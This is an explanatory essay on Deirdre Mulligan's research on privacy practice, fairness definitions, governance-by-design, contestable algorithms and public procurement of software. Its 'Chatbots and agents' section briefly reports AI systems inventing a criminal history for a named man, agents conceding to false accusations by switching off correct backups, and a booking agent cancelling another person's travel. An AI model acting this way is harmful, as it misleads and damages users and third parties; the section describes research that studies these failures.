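# Deirdre Mulligan's work on algorithmic accountability

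## Why does Mulligan treat the design of technology as a form of government?

Deirdre Mulligan is a scholar of law and technology and a professor in the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley. Mulligan studies how engineers and institutions build values such as privacy and fairness into technical systems, and how the public and professionals can question the result. CITRIS's *Deirdre Mulligan*, a profile from a University of California research institute, describes a career with roots in advocacy. Mulligan was staff counsel at the Center for Democracy & Technology, which defends civil liberties online, and later founding director of the Samuelson Law, Technology & Public Policy Clinic at Berkeley's law school. Mulligan is now also a faculty director of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology (BCLT), and has written for many years with Kenneth Bamberger, a Berkeley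 law professor. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Deirdre K. Mulligan* also lists a period as principal deputy US chief technology officer in the Biden White House.

Much of this work belongs to a field called values in design, which studies how technical choices favour some values and interests over others, and how to make those choices deliberately. For example, if a photo app publishes every picture unless the user objects, its developers have made a decision about privacy, even if they never discussed it. Engineers and policymakers used to treat values mostly as a matter for laws and company policies, applied from outside after the technology was built. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) describes a shift away from that view. Researchers first learned to criticise the values in existing technology, and some then set out to build technology that would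 promote chosen values, which is harder and takes sustained work across disciplines.

Privacy by design applies the idea to one value, by building privacy protection into a product or organisation from the start instead of adding it afterwards. The organisation matters as well as the product, because a company can encrypt its customer database and still hand the contents to any employee who asks. Scholars therefore use the term "sociotechnical system" for a technology together with the people, rules and institutions that determine its effects. Mulligan's best-known empirical study looked at the people and institutions.

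### What makes a company take privacy seriously

Bamberger and Mulligan's book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) compared large companies in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. Their earlier article *Privacy in Europe* (2013) reported the first European results and described the conventional wisdom they wanted to check. According to that view, American privacy law was weak because it was a patchwork of statutes with no dedicated agency to enforce it, while European law was strong because it applied one set of principles to every industry and had an independent agency to enforce them. Most reform proposals recommended that the United States become more like Europe.

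Bamberger and Mulligan thought this was a largely accurate account of the legal texts. But it did not explain why American companies had started spending heavily on privacy (hiring chief privacy officers, training staff, paying for audits and certification) even though the national statutes had not changed. It also did not explain why practice differed so much between European countries.

To find out why, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed the people doing the work. They reported the American research first, in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*. It relied on interviews with chief privacy officers whose peers had named them as industry leaders. *Why Are German and U.S. Practices so Similar* puts the total for all five countries at almost one hundred interviews. In *Bamberger, Mulligan talk ‘Privacy on the Ground’*, a 2016 video from the IAPP, the professional association for privacy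 officers, Bamberger says that they also spoke to engineers, lawyers, advocates and regulators.

Companies understood privacy differently in each country. Leading American firms treated it as a risk to manage and a question of customer trust, more than as an individual right that a firm satisfies by giving notice and collecting consent. Bamberger and Mulligan trace this to several pressures. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, had become an activist privacy regulator; state laws forced companies to disclose data breaches; and advocates, journalists and a fast-growing privacy profession kept pressing companies to protect privacy. German firms treated data protection as part of a broader ethical framework, gave their data protection officers more and more responsibilities, and spread privacy expertise through the business. Spanish companies treated privacy as compliance.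 The officer in charge tended to be rule-bound and isolated, which made it hard to work privacy into the rest of the firm, although some high-tech companies had begun to try. France had few people engaged in privacy debates, but its regulator was changing its methods and the role of the privacy officer was maturing.

According to the publisher's summary from Penguin, the strongest corporate practices were in Germany and the United States, where regulation was more ambiguous. Mulligan and Bamberger report that privacy officers in these two countries also had the most power and the most say in company strategy, even though the two countries' regulation was very different in substance.

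Vaguer rules can work better than detailed ones because they give the privacy officer a larger role. When a rule is detailed, a company knows when it has complied, so management can hand the checklist to someone junior and forget about it. A broad duty has no such stopping point if the regulator is active and its expectations change. The privacy officer then has to work out what regulators, advocates and customers will want next and turn that into decisions about products, which requires access to senior managers, and to engineers before the product ships. If nobody enforces a vague duty, companies can easily ignore it.

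This is decent evidence about how good privacy management works, but weaker evidence about what causes it. The American interviewees were acknowledged leaders, so their accounts show what is possible more than what is typical. Privacy officers also stand to benefit from a finding that their role matters. The study looked at how companies organised themselves rather than whether customers' data stayed safe. Only two of the five countries, Germany and the United States, were strong, so it is hard to separate the effect of ambiguous rules from that of their other advantages. The law has also changed. TeachPrivacy, a privacy and security blog, noted in 2016 that the EU's new General Data Protection Regulation carried penalties of 4% of global revenue, which gives senior managers a reason to pay attention whatever they think of their privacy officer.

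Still, the study locates a good deal of privacy protection in decisions that companies make internally, with the statute some way in the background.

### Why "make it fair" is not yet an instruction

A company or court that wants to build a value into a technology has to tell the engineers what to build, and naming the value is not enough. *This Thing Called Fairness* examines this problem for the word "fairness."

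Lawyers alone use "fairness" to cover several things. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or marital status. Disparate impact occurs when a rule looks neutral but falls harder on a protected group without a good enough business reason. For example, a lender that decides by ZIP code may shut out an ethnic group without ever looking at ethnicity. Due process concerns whether people can see the information behind a decision, challenge it and take part. Many social scientists see race as a social construct that has already shaped the records a system learns from, so deleting the race column from a database does not remove race from the data.

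Computer scientists need a fairness criterion that a program can check, and they have proposed many. The simplest is demographic parity, under which a system accepts the same proportion of each group. Mulligan and colleagues show that parity guarantees little. If a model accepts 80% of men after examining their characteristics, its developers could reach parity by drawing a random number from one to ten for each woman and rejecting her on a nine or ten. Women would then have an 80% acceptance rate too, but the decisions would ignore each woman's characteristics.

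The paper's main case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit further crimes, using re-arrest as a proxy for crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied its use in Broward County, Florida. Among people police did not re-arrest within two years, the tool had rated black defendants high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. The vendor, Northpointe, answered that a given score corresponded to the same risk of re-arrest regardless of race. The two sides differed over the definition of fairness, not over how the tool performed. Academics later proved that the two definitions conflict when the groups have different arrest rates.

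In a made-up example, police later re-arrest 60 of 100 defendants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B. In each group, the tool labels two-thirds of the re-arrested defendants "high-risk", and 80% of all the defendants it labels "high-risk" are re-arrested.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future re-arrests | 60 | 30 |
| Labelled high-risk, correctly | 40 | 20 |
| Labelled high-risk, wrongly | 10 | 5 |
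| People with no re-arrest | 40 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 10/40 = 25% | 5/70 = 7% |

The label means the same thing in both groups, as Northpointe wanted, and yet a person in group A who will stay out of trouble is more than three times as likely to get it. In general:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

Here p is the share of the group that police re-arrest, v is the share of high-risk labels that turn out correct, and t is the share of future re-arrests that the tool catches. If v and t are equal across groups, the group with the higher p must have a higher false positive rate, unless the tool raises no false alarms. To lower group A's false positive rate to 7% while still catching the same 40 people, the tool could wrongly label only about 3 people instead of 10. A high-risk label would then be correct 93% of the time in group A and 80% in group B, so judges would have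 to read it differently depending on the defendant's race.

Mulligan and colleagues decline to say which definition of fairness is correct. They point out that different definitions serve different people. Judges need scores they can interpret consistently, while defendants want protection from a wrong label. A programmer told only to "make it fair" ends up choosing between these definitions.

The word "algorithm" also means different things to different scholars. The computer scientist Donald Knuth uses it for a finite series of precisely defined steps. The communications scholar Christian Sandvig uses it for the whole process in which people use a computer to do something, including how they market it. The wider meaning is more useful for discussing COMPAS, because a score has no effect until somebody acts on it. The sociologist Angèle Christin, whose fieldwork the paper draws on, found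 probation officers adjusting the inputs until the tool produced the score they thought a defendant deserved, and a senior judge who said he did not look at the numbers. Changing the formula would have made little difference in that judge's courtroom. If the aim is to get defendants to turn up for trial, reminders of the trial date might serve both sides better than either version of the score.

The paper proposes a "fairness analytic", a structured set of questions under six headings: theory, relationship to society, unfairness, protection, provision and context. Users ask what fairness is for in a given setting, whom it protects, who could violate it and where the system's boundary lies. This looks like a good way to find out what people disagree about. The paper applies the analytic only to COMPAS, in retrospect, so there is little evidence of how it performs in a live project. By design,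 the analytic does not resolve the disagreement, so someone still has to choose a definition, and if nobody with public authority does, the developers will.

### Design as regulation

In *Saving Governance-By-Design*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2018) examine governance-by-design, the purposeful use of technology to embed values or policies and so regulate behaviour. They consider who should make the choices it involves.

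The argument starts from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's observation that "code is law". Under an ordinary copyright statute, people who copy a film risk legal consequences, and a court can consider the circumstances afterwards. If a film player blocks copying, a court has nothing to consider. If the law lets a teacher copy a short clip for a class, that exception exists in practice only if the player's designers thought to include it. Other scholars have moved in the same direction. Prifti and colleagues (2024) describe a shift in theories of regulation, from defining it as rules that the state enacts and enforces towards looking at the functions it performs. On the newer view, a film player can be a regulator's instrument as well as a product.

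Legislatures debate and vote, and agencies usually have to publish a proposal and take comments, but product teams have no such duty. *Saving Governance-By-Design* argues that once a technology is in use, people no longer recognize the political choice built into it. People who might have objected to a policy see it as just a feature of the technology.

The article also criticizes courts, agencies and Congress for taking up design questions haphazardly, usually considering only one value, or two that they set against each other. Engineers, and researchers who study how technology affects values, almost never take part. A committee responsible for copyright will ask whether a technical measure prevents copying, but it has much less reason to ask how the measure affects privacy or free expression, or whether technology is the right tool at all.

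*Public Law Norms for "Governance-by-Design"* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2018) gives an early American example, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, which required telecommunications networks to give law enforcement access to certain user information. Police could already get court orders for wiretaps, but new digital networks threatened to make the orders difficult to carry out. Congress therefore required carriers to build in the capacity for interception. The equipment serving every customer would contain it, although the police would only ever have orders against a few of them. The requirement built one value, effective law enforcement, into the network's design, but it weakened another, security, because a built-in way to intercept calls is also a target for anyone who can break into the carrier. Congress voted on the principle in public, but much of the detail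 went to industry standards bodies. Bamberger and Mulligan worry about the influence of private actors such as companies and standard-setters, which have the expertise but also have their own interests.

Voting machines are a clearer example of neglected values. *Saving Governance-By-Design* lists voting among the rights that government through technology has eroded. After the disputed presidential election of 2000, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act of 2002 to modernise voting equipment. *The Right to Vote Securely* describes the law as well-meant, but says it led to the widespread adoption of machines, often with touchscreens, that record votes electronically and were generally less secure than the punch cards and scanned paper ballots they replaced. If such a machine keeps no paper record, a recount can only rely on the same software that produced the first count. A product feature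 therefore determined whether a losing candidate could get a meaningful recount, which is a matter of election policy. In 2007 California's Secretary of State appointed an expert team, including Mulligan, to examine the security, accuracy, reliability and accessibility of voting systems the state had already certified.

Paper has since become the usual safeguard against faulty or hacked software again. But paper is difficult for some voters with disabilities, and the Center for Civic Design's *Innovation for accessible and secure voting* finds no clear resolution of the tension between access and security more than twenty years after the Act. Such problems can arise even when everyone acts in good faith, if the people choosing the equipment think about one problem at a time.

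### Four remedies, and a problem with one of them

Mulligan and Bamberger do not want governments to stop using technology this way. They propose four rules for doing it better.

Decision-makers should put human and public rights first, so that narrower goals such as easier policing or stronger copyright do not take priority by default. Regulators need broad authority and technical expertise. For Congress, Bamberger and Mulligan suggest that several committees review and shape each bill, because each has a limited agenda and limited knowledge. Policymaking should also stay public, even in settings that look merely technical, such as a standards body or a government purchasing office.

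The remaining rule is to design with modesty and restraint, so that choices stay open. Bamberger and Mulligan distinguish "enabling" a value from "baking it in". A system enables a value when people can change its default to get a different outcome. It bakes the value in when its basic architecture forces one behaviour and hides that there was a choice. Restraint matters because designers misread laws, laws change, and software can keep enforcing an old misreading for decades.

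One worry is that a protection is weaker if someone can switch it off. The dispute between Apple and the FBI is a good test. Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general who teaches law at Duke University, recounts that the FBI wanted to search a phone it believed held evidence in a terrorism case. The phone's owner, a county health department, had given permission, but Apple's encryption kept the FBI out. The FBI obtained a court order compelling Apple to help, Apple resisted, and the Justice Department dropped the case once the FBI had found another way in.

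On its own, the rule about restraint seems to favour the FBI, because a phone that stays locked by default but opens under a court order supports more than one outcome, unlike a phone that its maker cannot open. But for a dissident or a journalist, the second phone is worth having precisely because its maker cannot open it. If Apple can open a phone for an American court, other governments can demand the same.

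Mulligan and Bamberger can reply that their framework also requires putting rights first, which one can read as a limit on how much flexibility is desirable. This helps but doesn't settle the case, because privacy is a right, and people who want the phone opened will say that public safety protects rights too. The rule about publicness favors their side, since a private company had decided how far a lawful search could reach by choosing its encryption, and nobody had voted on it. The four rules identify what is at stake, but they don't establish which should take priority when they conflict.

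The objection seems right in some cases and wrong in others, depending on who controls the setting and whether mistakes can be reversed. A changeable default is better when people reasonably disagree and errors are easy to correct. There is a strong case for building the protection in when the likely threat is the party that could change the default, or when the harm is permanent, as with a leaked secret. Anyone who distinguishes between enabling and baking in therefore also needs to specify who may change the default and by what procedure.

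Hard-wiring one feature can also keep other choices open. No software update can alter a paper ballot, so a county can replace its counting software next year and still check what the old software did.

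## What makes an algorithmic system contestable?

A changeable default only helps people who can tell when it is giving bad results. That is hard with machine learning, where software works out its own rules from data. In the 2020 book chapter *Shaping Our Tools*, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan argue that designers should make such systems contestable, meaning that people can question, challenge and reshape the systems' outputs and reasoning, during use as well as on appeal. The chapter is mostly about professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, who remain responsible for the decisions they make using a machine's predictions.

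### Why professionals struggle to question a prediction

Engineers built older decision-support software, known as expert systems, by asking specialists how they reached decisions and writing the answers down as rules, which other specialists could read and dispute. A predictive system derives its rules from past records instead. Kluttz and colleagues contrast predicting whether a patient will return to the hospital within thirty days, which can be checked against admission logs, with predicting whether a patient has pneumonia, which a doctor has to diagnose. A system trained on doctors' diagnoses learns to imitate doctors, including any mistakes they make regularly.

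The derived rules may also be opaque. A doctor can follow a short decision tree from top to bottom, but a neural network has no comparable list of rules, so the doctor has to guess how it reaches its results by comparing inputs with outputs. The guess may not stay right, because the system's behaviour varies from case to case and over time. A radiologist might learn from experience that a tool overestimates the risk for one kind of patient, but this may no longer be true after the vendor retrains it.

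### Explaining a breast-cancer prediction

One common answer is transparency, meaning openness about a system's existence, rules, data or outputs. US law already requires several kinds. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to announce new systems of records, the Freedom of Information Act lets people request documents about how a process works, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected credit applicants to the main reasons for the decision. Statisticians expect further disclosure, including how researchers gathered and cleaned the data and chose their thresholds.

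The chapter's running example is a classifier that sorts patients into low, medium and high risk of breast cancer. A hospital could publish the code and describe the training data, which would help a researcher test the system but do little to help a doctor decide about one patient.

Explainability, a system's capacity to give understandable reasons for its outputs, comes closer to what the doctor needs. Kluttz and colleagues rely on Tim Miller's review of more than 200 social-science articles, which found that people's explanations are causal, contrastive, selective and social. A causal explanation gives the reason a patient is high-risk, while a contrastive one gives the reason the patient is high-risk rather than medium-risk.

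Suppose the classifier adds up points and labels a patient medium-risk from 40 points and high-risk from 70. One patient gets 45 points for age, 26 for dense breast tissue and 3 for family history, a total of 74. The causal explanation is that all three contributed, mainly age and tissue density. The contrastive explanation is that density made the difference between medium and high, because without it the patient would have 48 points. Without the family history, the total would still be 71. If the doctor asks "Why high rather than low?", the answer changes to age, because the other two factors add up to only 29.

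Kluttz and colleagues think contrastive explanations suit classifiers better than causal ones, since a classifier picks one label from a fixed set. They also point out that a causal explanation accounts for the label, not the disease. Density caused the program to print "high-risk", but this is not evidence that density causes cancer, because the program has only found a correlation.

A realistic model might use 500 features. Printing the contribution of each would be a complete explanation but nearly useless, because the doctor could not tell which few mattered. The important features may differ between patients and change over time. In many models the features also interact. For example, the effect of density may depend on age, so there is no fixed number of points to print for density.

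Even with a good explanation, the doctor can only accept the label or ignore it. Suppose the radiologist knows that the scanner was badly calibrated that week, so the density reading is probably wrong. In a contestable system, the radiologist could mark the reading as unreliable, see the label change to medium, and record the reason where the developers would find it. The developers could then check other patients who used the same scanner. Kluttz and colleagues contrast this with handling challenges outside the system, through an exception procedure or an appeal.

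The scanner also illustrates a point made in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), that errors sometimes originate outside the model's internal logic. An explanation of the model could be accurate while the label was wrong.

For practical guidance the chapter turns to Hirsch and colleagues, who designed a machine-learning tool for assessing psychotherapy and worried that managers would use it as a blunt way to grade therapists. They offer three design principles:

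- Developers should introduce a system in phases, with expert users who have real opportunities to give feedback, and improve its accuracy as they go.
- Users should be able to trace a prediction down from the summary score to what produced it. A therapist with a low rating could then find the part of the session responsible and dispute how the software read it.
- Users should be able to ask questions and record disagreement, and the system should monitor its aggregate effects. One therapist's complaint may look like a grievance, whereas fifty complaints about clients who speak the same dialect suggest a fault.

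Kluttz and colleagues acknowledge that research on explanations is inconclusive, with some studies finding that they improve decisions and others that they worsen them. Their own proposal, contestable design, is open to the same doubt, because a doctor who can overrule a classifier might do so when the classifier is right. The chapter reports no trial comparing decisions made with and without contestable design.

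### When lawyers hand document review to software

The chapter's main professional case is a handoff, the transfer of a function from one kind of actor to another. Mulligan and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed this idea in *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design* (2020). They argue that replacing one kind of component with another can matter ethically even when the new one does the same job, because the two work in different ways and those differences affect which values a system serves.

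*Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens* (Abdu, Chambers et al., 2024), which Mulligan co-wrote, lists what an analyst should examine: the system's function, its components, where they connect, how they act on one another, and what triggered the change. Mulligan and Nissenbaum use the example of unlocking a phone. Passcodes and fingerprint readers both keep strangers out, but switching from passcodes to fingerprints changed the roles of users and developers and the threats to privacy. For instance, an owner can refuse to reveal a passcode, but somebody can press a sleeping owner's finger to a sensor. *Through the Handoff Lens* (Goldenfein, Mulligan and Nissenbaum, 2019) applies the same analysis to self-driving cars.

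In US litigation, each side must give the other relevant documents during discovery, though it may withhold some, such as confidential legal advice. Lawyers used to read the documents themselves. With predictive coding, a lawyer who knows the case marks a sample as relevant or irrelevant, software scores the rest, and the team reviews everything above a cut-off. The practice is now so routine that *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology-Assisted Review* (Guruli, 2026) recommends that junior lawyers learn the fundamentals. Document review is still the most expensive part of discovery.

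Choosing the software's cut-off involves a legal judgment about how much effort a case justifies. Suppose 5,000 of a company's 100,000 emails are relevant. At a high cut-off, the software selects 12,000 emails, including 4,000 of the relevant ones. At a lower cut-off, it selects 25,000, including 4,600 of the relevant ones. The lower cut-off finds 600 more relevant emails, but someone has to read another 13,000 emails to get them. A lawyer who keeps the vendor's default lets the vendor decide whether that extra effort is justified. Kluttz and colleagues recommend that professionals choose such thresholds in the context of use, and that the choice stay visible.

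A lawyer might also find a rejected email in which two managers agree to discuss a safety problem only by phone. The software scored it low because the training sample consisted mostly of technical reports. A contestable tool would show what produced the score, let the lawyer relabel the email, and rescore similar ones. With an ordinary tool, the mistake may go unnoticed unless the other side complains to a judge, which is slow and expensive and settles only one case.

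For *AI, Professionals, and Professional Work* (2019), the conference version of their article *Automated Decision Support Technologies and the Legal Profession*, Mulligan and Kluttz interviewed the people who develop and sell these tools and the legal professionals who decide whether to use them. They report that the tools and their vendors are reshaping relationships between lawyers and clients, and that lawyers are struggling to work out what their professional duties now require. They conclude, as the chapter does, that regulation should put lawyers and software "in deeper conversation" instead of leaving lawyers to rely on legal remedies outside the system. The interviews are good evidence of the problem but do not test whether such regulation would solve it.

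An earlier draft by Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019), also called *Shaping Our Tools*, applied the argument beyond law, to software that supports medical decisions. Congress has exempted some such software from regulation as a medical device, provided clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Courts also expect professionals to keep using their own judgment. In one American case, pilots relied on a flight chart that showed ground features and elevation on different scales. The appeals court refused to excuse them completely and divided the fault.

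Kluttz and colleagues mention but do not resolve the danger that users will be blamed for a system they barely control. Madeleine Elish, a researcher on automation, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A "disagree" button could make this worse, since a vendor can always say that the lawyer should have pressed it. The chapter presents contestable design's ability to signal from the start who is responsible as an advantage, but that seems fair only if the user also has the time and information to object.

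Contestability has another limit in predictive coding, where the lawyer correcting the software works for a client who may prefer that some emails not be found. A missing email harms the opponent, who has no access to the tool. The publisher's summary of *Shaping Our Tools* describes contestable systems as ones "those subject to algorithmic decisions" can challenge, but the chapter's design advice is nearly all for the professional.

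The chapter ends by describing some partial tools. Google's What-If Tool lets users change the data and watch the predictions change. LIME approximates a complicated model with a simpler one around a single case. Both only supply information, and someone would still have to build an interface that lets professionals act on it. Kluttz and colleagues call contestable design "a research agenda, not a suite of settled techniques to deploy."

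### Who can afford to object

People outside a profession usually have less knowledge and power than those inside it, and the 2020 US census suggests that openness alone does not make up for this. The Census Bureau must keep individual answers confidential. It used to do this by methods such as swapping or suppressing records, and it kept the details secret. For 2020 it adopted differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures. A smaller value of a parameter called epsilon gives more privacy but less accuracy. The Bureau could now publish its method without weakening the protection, and it made a serious effort to explain the method and invite comment.

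The Census Bureau did not win the trust it had hoped for. Abdu and colleagues argue that it opened up the technical design much more than the value judgments behind it. For example, the Bureau decided to alter the 2020 population counts for every area smaller than a state, although local and tribal governments depend on them. In 2010 it had published the population of each census block exactly as counted. Abdu and colleagues conclude that publishing documents is not enough, and that communities also need experts they trust to interpret them.

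Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, found something similar among people seeking housing. They interviewed 44 applicants, officials and intermediaries, such as lawyers and charity workers, around Chennai in India and Boston in the United States. Neither place used algorithms for these decisions. The researchers wanted to know how people contest refusals before the decisions are automated.

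Explanations were necessary but far from sufficient for contesting decisions. Applicants in India lost income travelling to government offices, and some feared retaliation from officials. In the Boston area, people generally had ten days to answer the housing authority's letters, and some immigrants thought an appeal would look like making trouble. One woman from El Salvador successfully appealed a decision to deny her priority status without understanding the explanation for it, because she had help from a case manager who did. Asked afterwards about the reason for the denial, she said, "I still don't understand actually why we were denied."

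The study may overstate how much intermediaries matter, because the researchers found many of their interviewees through charities, lawyers and case managers. But people without such help are probably worse off, so the conclusion that contesting is burdensome seems safe. In their summary for Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, the researchers suggest having the system do some of the work. It could request more information before refusing an applicant who is close to the cut-off, and offer to put applicants in touch with an intermediary. Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, have since worked with social counsellors to design an interface for understanding and challenging a system that detects welfare fraud.

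Researchers disagree about how much "contestability" should cover. In 2022, Kars Alfrink and colleagues developed a framework of system features and practices for developers. Karusala and colleagues summarise it as ranging from safeguards that developers build in to tools for overriding, scrutinising or appealing decisions and the algorithm itself. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* adopts a much narrower definition, limited to giving people information they can use to demand that someone revoke a decision about them.

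*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) also focuses on reversing decisions, and separates contestability from "recourse". A bank offers recourse when it tells a rejected applicant to earn £3,000 more and reapply, on the assumption that the refusal was correct. An applicant who replies that the bank recorded the wrong income is contesting the refusal. This narrow definition is easier to test, but it leaves out the radiologist and the lawyer, who want to correct a system before it has decided anything.

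Wider challenges are also harder to win outright. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), which examines the people contesting AI systems and how institutions respond, finds that success is often partial, reversible or limited in scope.

### Chatbots and agents

Credit law lets people correct a false entry in a file, but a language model can produce a false statement about someone that appears in no file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two complaints by the privacy group noyb, one in Austria in 2024 about a wrong date of birth that OpenAI said it could not correct, and one in Norway in 2025 about a criminal history that ChatGPT had invented for a named man. A taskforce of European data-protection authorities has said that technical difficulty does not excuse a company from the duty of accuracy. It remains unsettled whether a company can meet that duty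 by filtering out the false statement without changing the model.

Designers can structure a language model's reasoning so that people can correct it. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) presents ArgEval, which sets out arguments for and against each medical treatment and scores each one. In one test, the researchers disagreed with the system's recommendations for one patient, so they slightly changed the scores of the arguments about one radiotherapy option and clarified the descriptions of two parameters related to surgery. This corrected the recommendations for that patient and substantially improved performance on other cases, because all the cases share the same general arguments. This process is close to what Kluttz and colleagues had in mind. However, it was demonstrated only once, and the people who contested the recommendations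 had built the system.

Most people challenge a chatbot by telling it that it is wrong, and it may concede too readily. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) points out that an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools) can be led into errors and policy breaches if it concedes to every challenge, and cannot be corrected if it concedes to none. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines how agents damage correct work after a false accusation. In one scenario, an agent has correctly set up hourly backups, and a senior database administrator blames them for slowing the system down. The researchers check whether the agent looks for evidence or just switches the backups off. *Shaping Our Tools* could mostly assume that the challenger was an expert, but a public chatbot needs some way to judge challenges as well as receive them.

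Agents also affect people who never talk to them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The operator may have a complete log, while the passenger has no notice, no reference number and nobody to ask. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found records of the agent's activity clearly visible in 37, but a way to contest an action in only one. This count may understate how many agents are contestable, because 46 of the documents were research papers, which have little reason to describe a complaints procedure, and companies may have procedures they do not publish.

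*AgentArcEval* (2025), which presents a method for evaluating the design of agents, proposes measuring how long disputes take to resolve and what share of contested decisions end in a meaningful correction. Evaluators would also need to check whether the challenges were justified, because otherwise an agent that gave in to every challenge could score highly.

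## Why should buying an algorithm count as making policy?

When a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis, the file included a score from COMPAS, the tool for predicting re-arrest that ProPublica later examined in Florida. Loomis objected that the tool took gender into account, and appealed up to the US Supreme Court. In 2017 the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, agreed that using gender in such scores raised a serious constitutional question. But the Solicitor General advised the justices not to take this case because "it is unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender," and they declined to hear it.

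None of the courts involved had managed to find out. Wisconsin said it gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender. The choice of comparison group can change the result. A woman's answers might put her among the riskiest tenth of women but near the middle of all offenders. In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) looked for evidence that the state had discussed this choice when it bought the software, and found none. They conclude that Wisconsin left the choice to the vendor.

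Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger's paper "Procurement as Policy" criticizes a "procurement mindset" in government. Procurement is how governments buy goods and services, including software, and its rules mostly aim at a good price and fair competition between bidders. Usually only a losing bidder can challenge the result. An official can follow all these rules without asking how the software treats men and women.

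Wisconsin was not unusual. The legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed public-records requests about six algorithmic programs with 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, could supply both its algorithm and substantial detail about how developers had built it. Most of the others had no access to the algorithm, and most had no record of what problem the software was supposed to solve or how anyone would measure its success. Some agencies may know more than they recorded, but a missing record is still a problem if they later have to defend their decisions.

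### Five choices that somebody has to make

Mulligan and Bamberger identify five design choices that can settle questions of policy.

One is what the system optimises, meaning what counts as a good result. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 people will reoffend, and the agency can set the tool's threshold for a "high-risk" label at either of two levels.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
| --- | --- | --- |
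| People flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Reoffenders caught | 80 | 50 |
| Reoffenders missed | 20 | 50 |
| False alarms | 220 | 70 |

Threshold A catches 30 more reoffenders than B but wrongly flags 150 more people. A is therefore better only if missing a reoffender is worse than five false alarms, and the data cannot determine whether it is. Asking the vendor for the most accurate tool doesn't help, because that means counting the two kinds of error equally. Threshold A makes 240 errors and B makes 120, but a tool that flagged nobody would make only 100.

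Optimising over a whole population can also hide a small group that behaves differently. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture disqualified several grocery stores, which served mainly Muslim East African families, from accepting food stamps. A system had flagged large purchases made minutes apart and totals in whole dollars as apparent fraud. A reporter, Florangela Davila, found ordinary explanations. Women often shopped together, families without cars bought a lot at once, and customers ordered halal meat by the dollar instead of by the pound. Mulligan and Bamberger consider the choice between one model of fraud for everybody and separate models for different groups a policy decision.

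The target variable is what the software predicts. An agency may want to predict crime, but nobody has a record of every crime, so developers use re-arrest. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, two people who behave identically, one in each, can have different chances of re-arrest, and the software will treat this as a difference in risk. An evaluation for California's prison department recommended against COMPAS partly because there was little evidence that it measured what it was supposed to measure.

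Developers also choose a type of model, and with it a theory of how the world works. PredPol, a program that dozens of American police departments have used to predict crime, uses mathematics from the study of earthquakes. It divides crimes into background events and "aftershocks" that an earlier crime sets off nearby. Earthquake aftershocks become rarer with time and distance, but a burglary or an assault may not lead to further crimes in the same way, or at all. Police also learn about only some crimes, and how many depends on who is willing to report them. A police department that buys the program adopts this theory of crime, whether or not anyone there has examined it.

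The training data determines whose behaviour the model learns from. The California evaluators doubted that formulas derived from probationers in New York would work for California's prisoners and parolees. A report to Wisconsin had stressed the need to test COMPAS on local offenders, but the state had not done so when the court sentenced Loomis. Choosing the data also means deciding whether to use gender. A vendor may say that including it makes predictions more accurate for both men and women, but Mulligan and Bamberger argue that accuracy alone does not justify it under the Supreme Court's equal-protection decisions.

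The last choice is how staff interact with the system. Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition, had a default confidence threshold of 80%, although Amazon's guide recommended 99% or more for many police uses. Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union kept the default when they compared members of Congress with a database of arrest photographs. The service wrongly matched 28 members, about 5%, and the errors fell disproportionately on African-American and Latino members. Office rules matter too. If judges must explain in writing why they departed from a risk score, but not why they followed it, following it is easier and safer.

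Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS, provided that reports containing the scores carried a warning that no Wisconsin validation study was complete and that the vendor kept the model secret. Mulligan and Bamberger doubt that this warning protects anyone, because judges lack the training to work out how far to discount a score.

### When a design choice needs reasons

The federal Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and take public comments before adopting it. This procedure, called notice and comment, does not apply to matters of agency management or to contracts. In 1969 an official advisory body recommended removing the exemption for contracts. The exemption remains, but some departments gave it up voluntarily. The Department of Agriculture followed notice and comment for 42 years, until 2013.

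Mulligan and Bamberger judge whether an agency is making policy by what a system does once it is in use, instead of by how the agency acquired it. They find two signs of policymaking in the case law.

One sign that a decision makes policy is that it limits what officials can decide later. In *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974), the Parole Board had issued a table that combined the seriousness of an offence with a score for the prisoner to give a range of months in prison. The Board called the table general guidance, but the appeals court disagreed because calculating the score was "a purely mechanical operation" and the table left only a narrow range. The court held that the public should have had a chance to comment. A modern risk score is similar, but the agency that buys it may not know how it is calculated.

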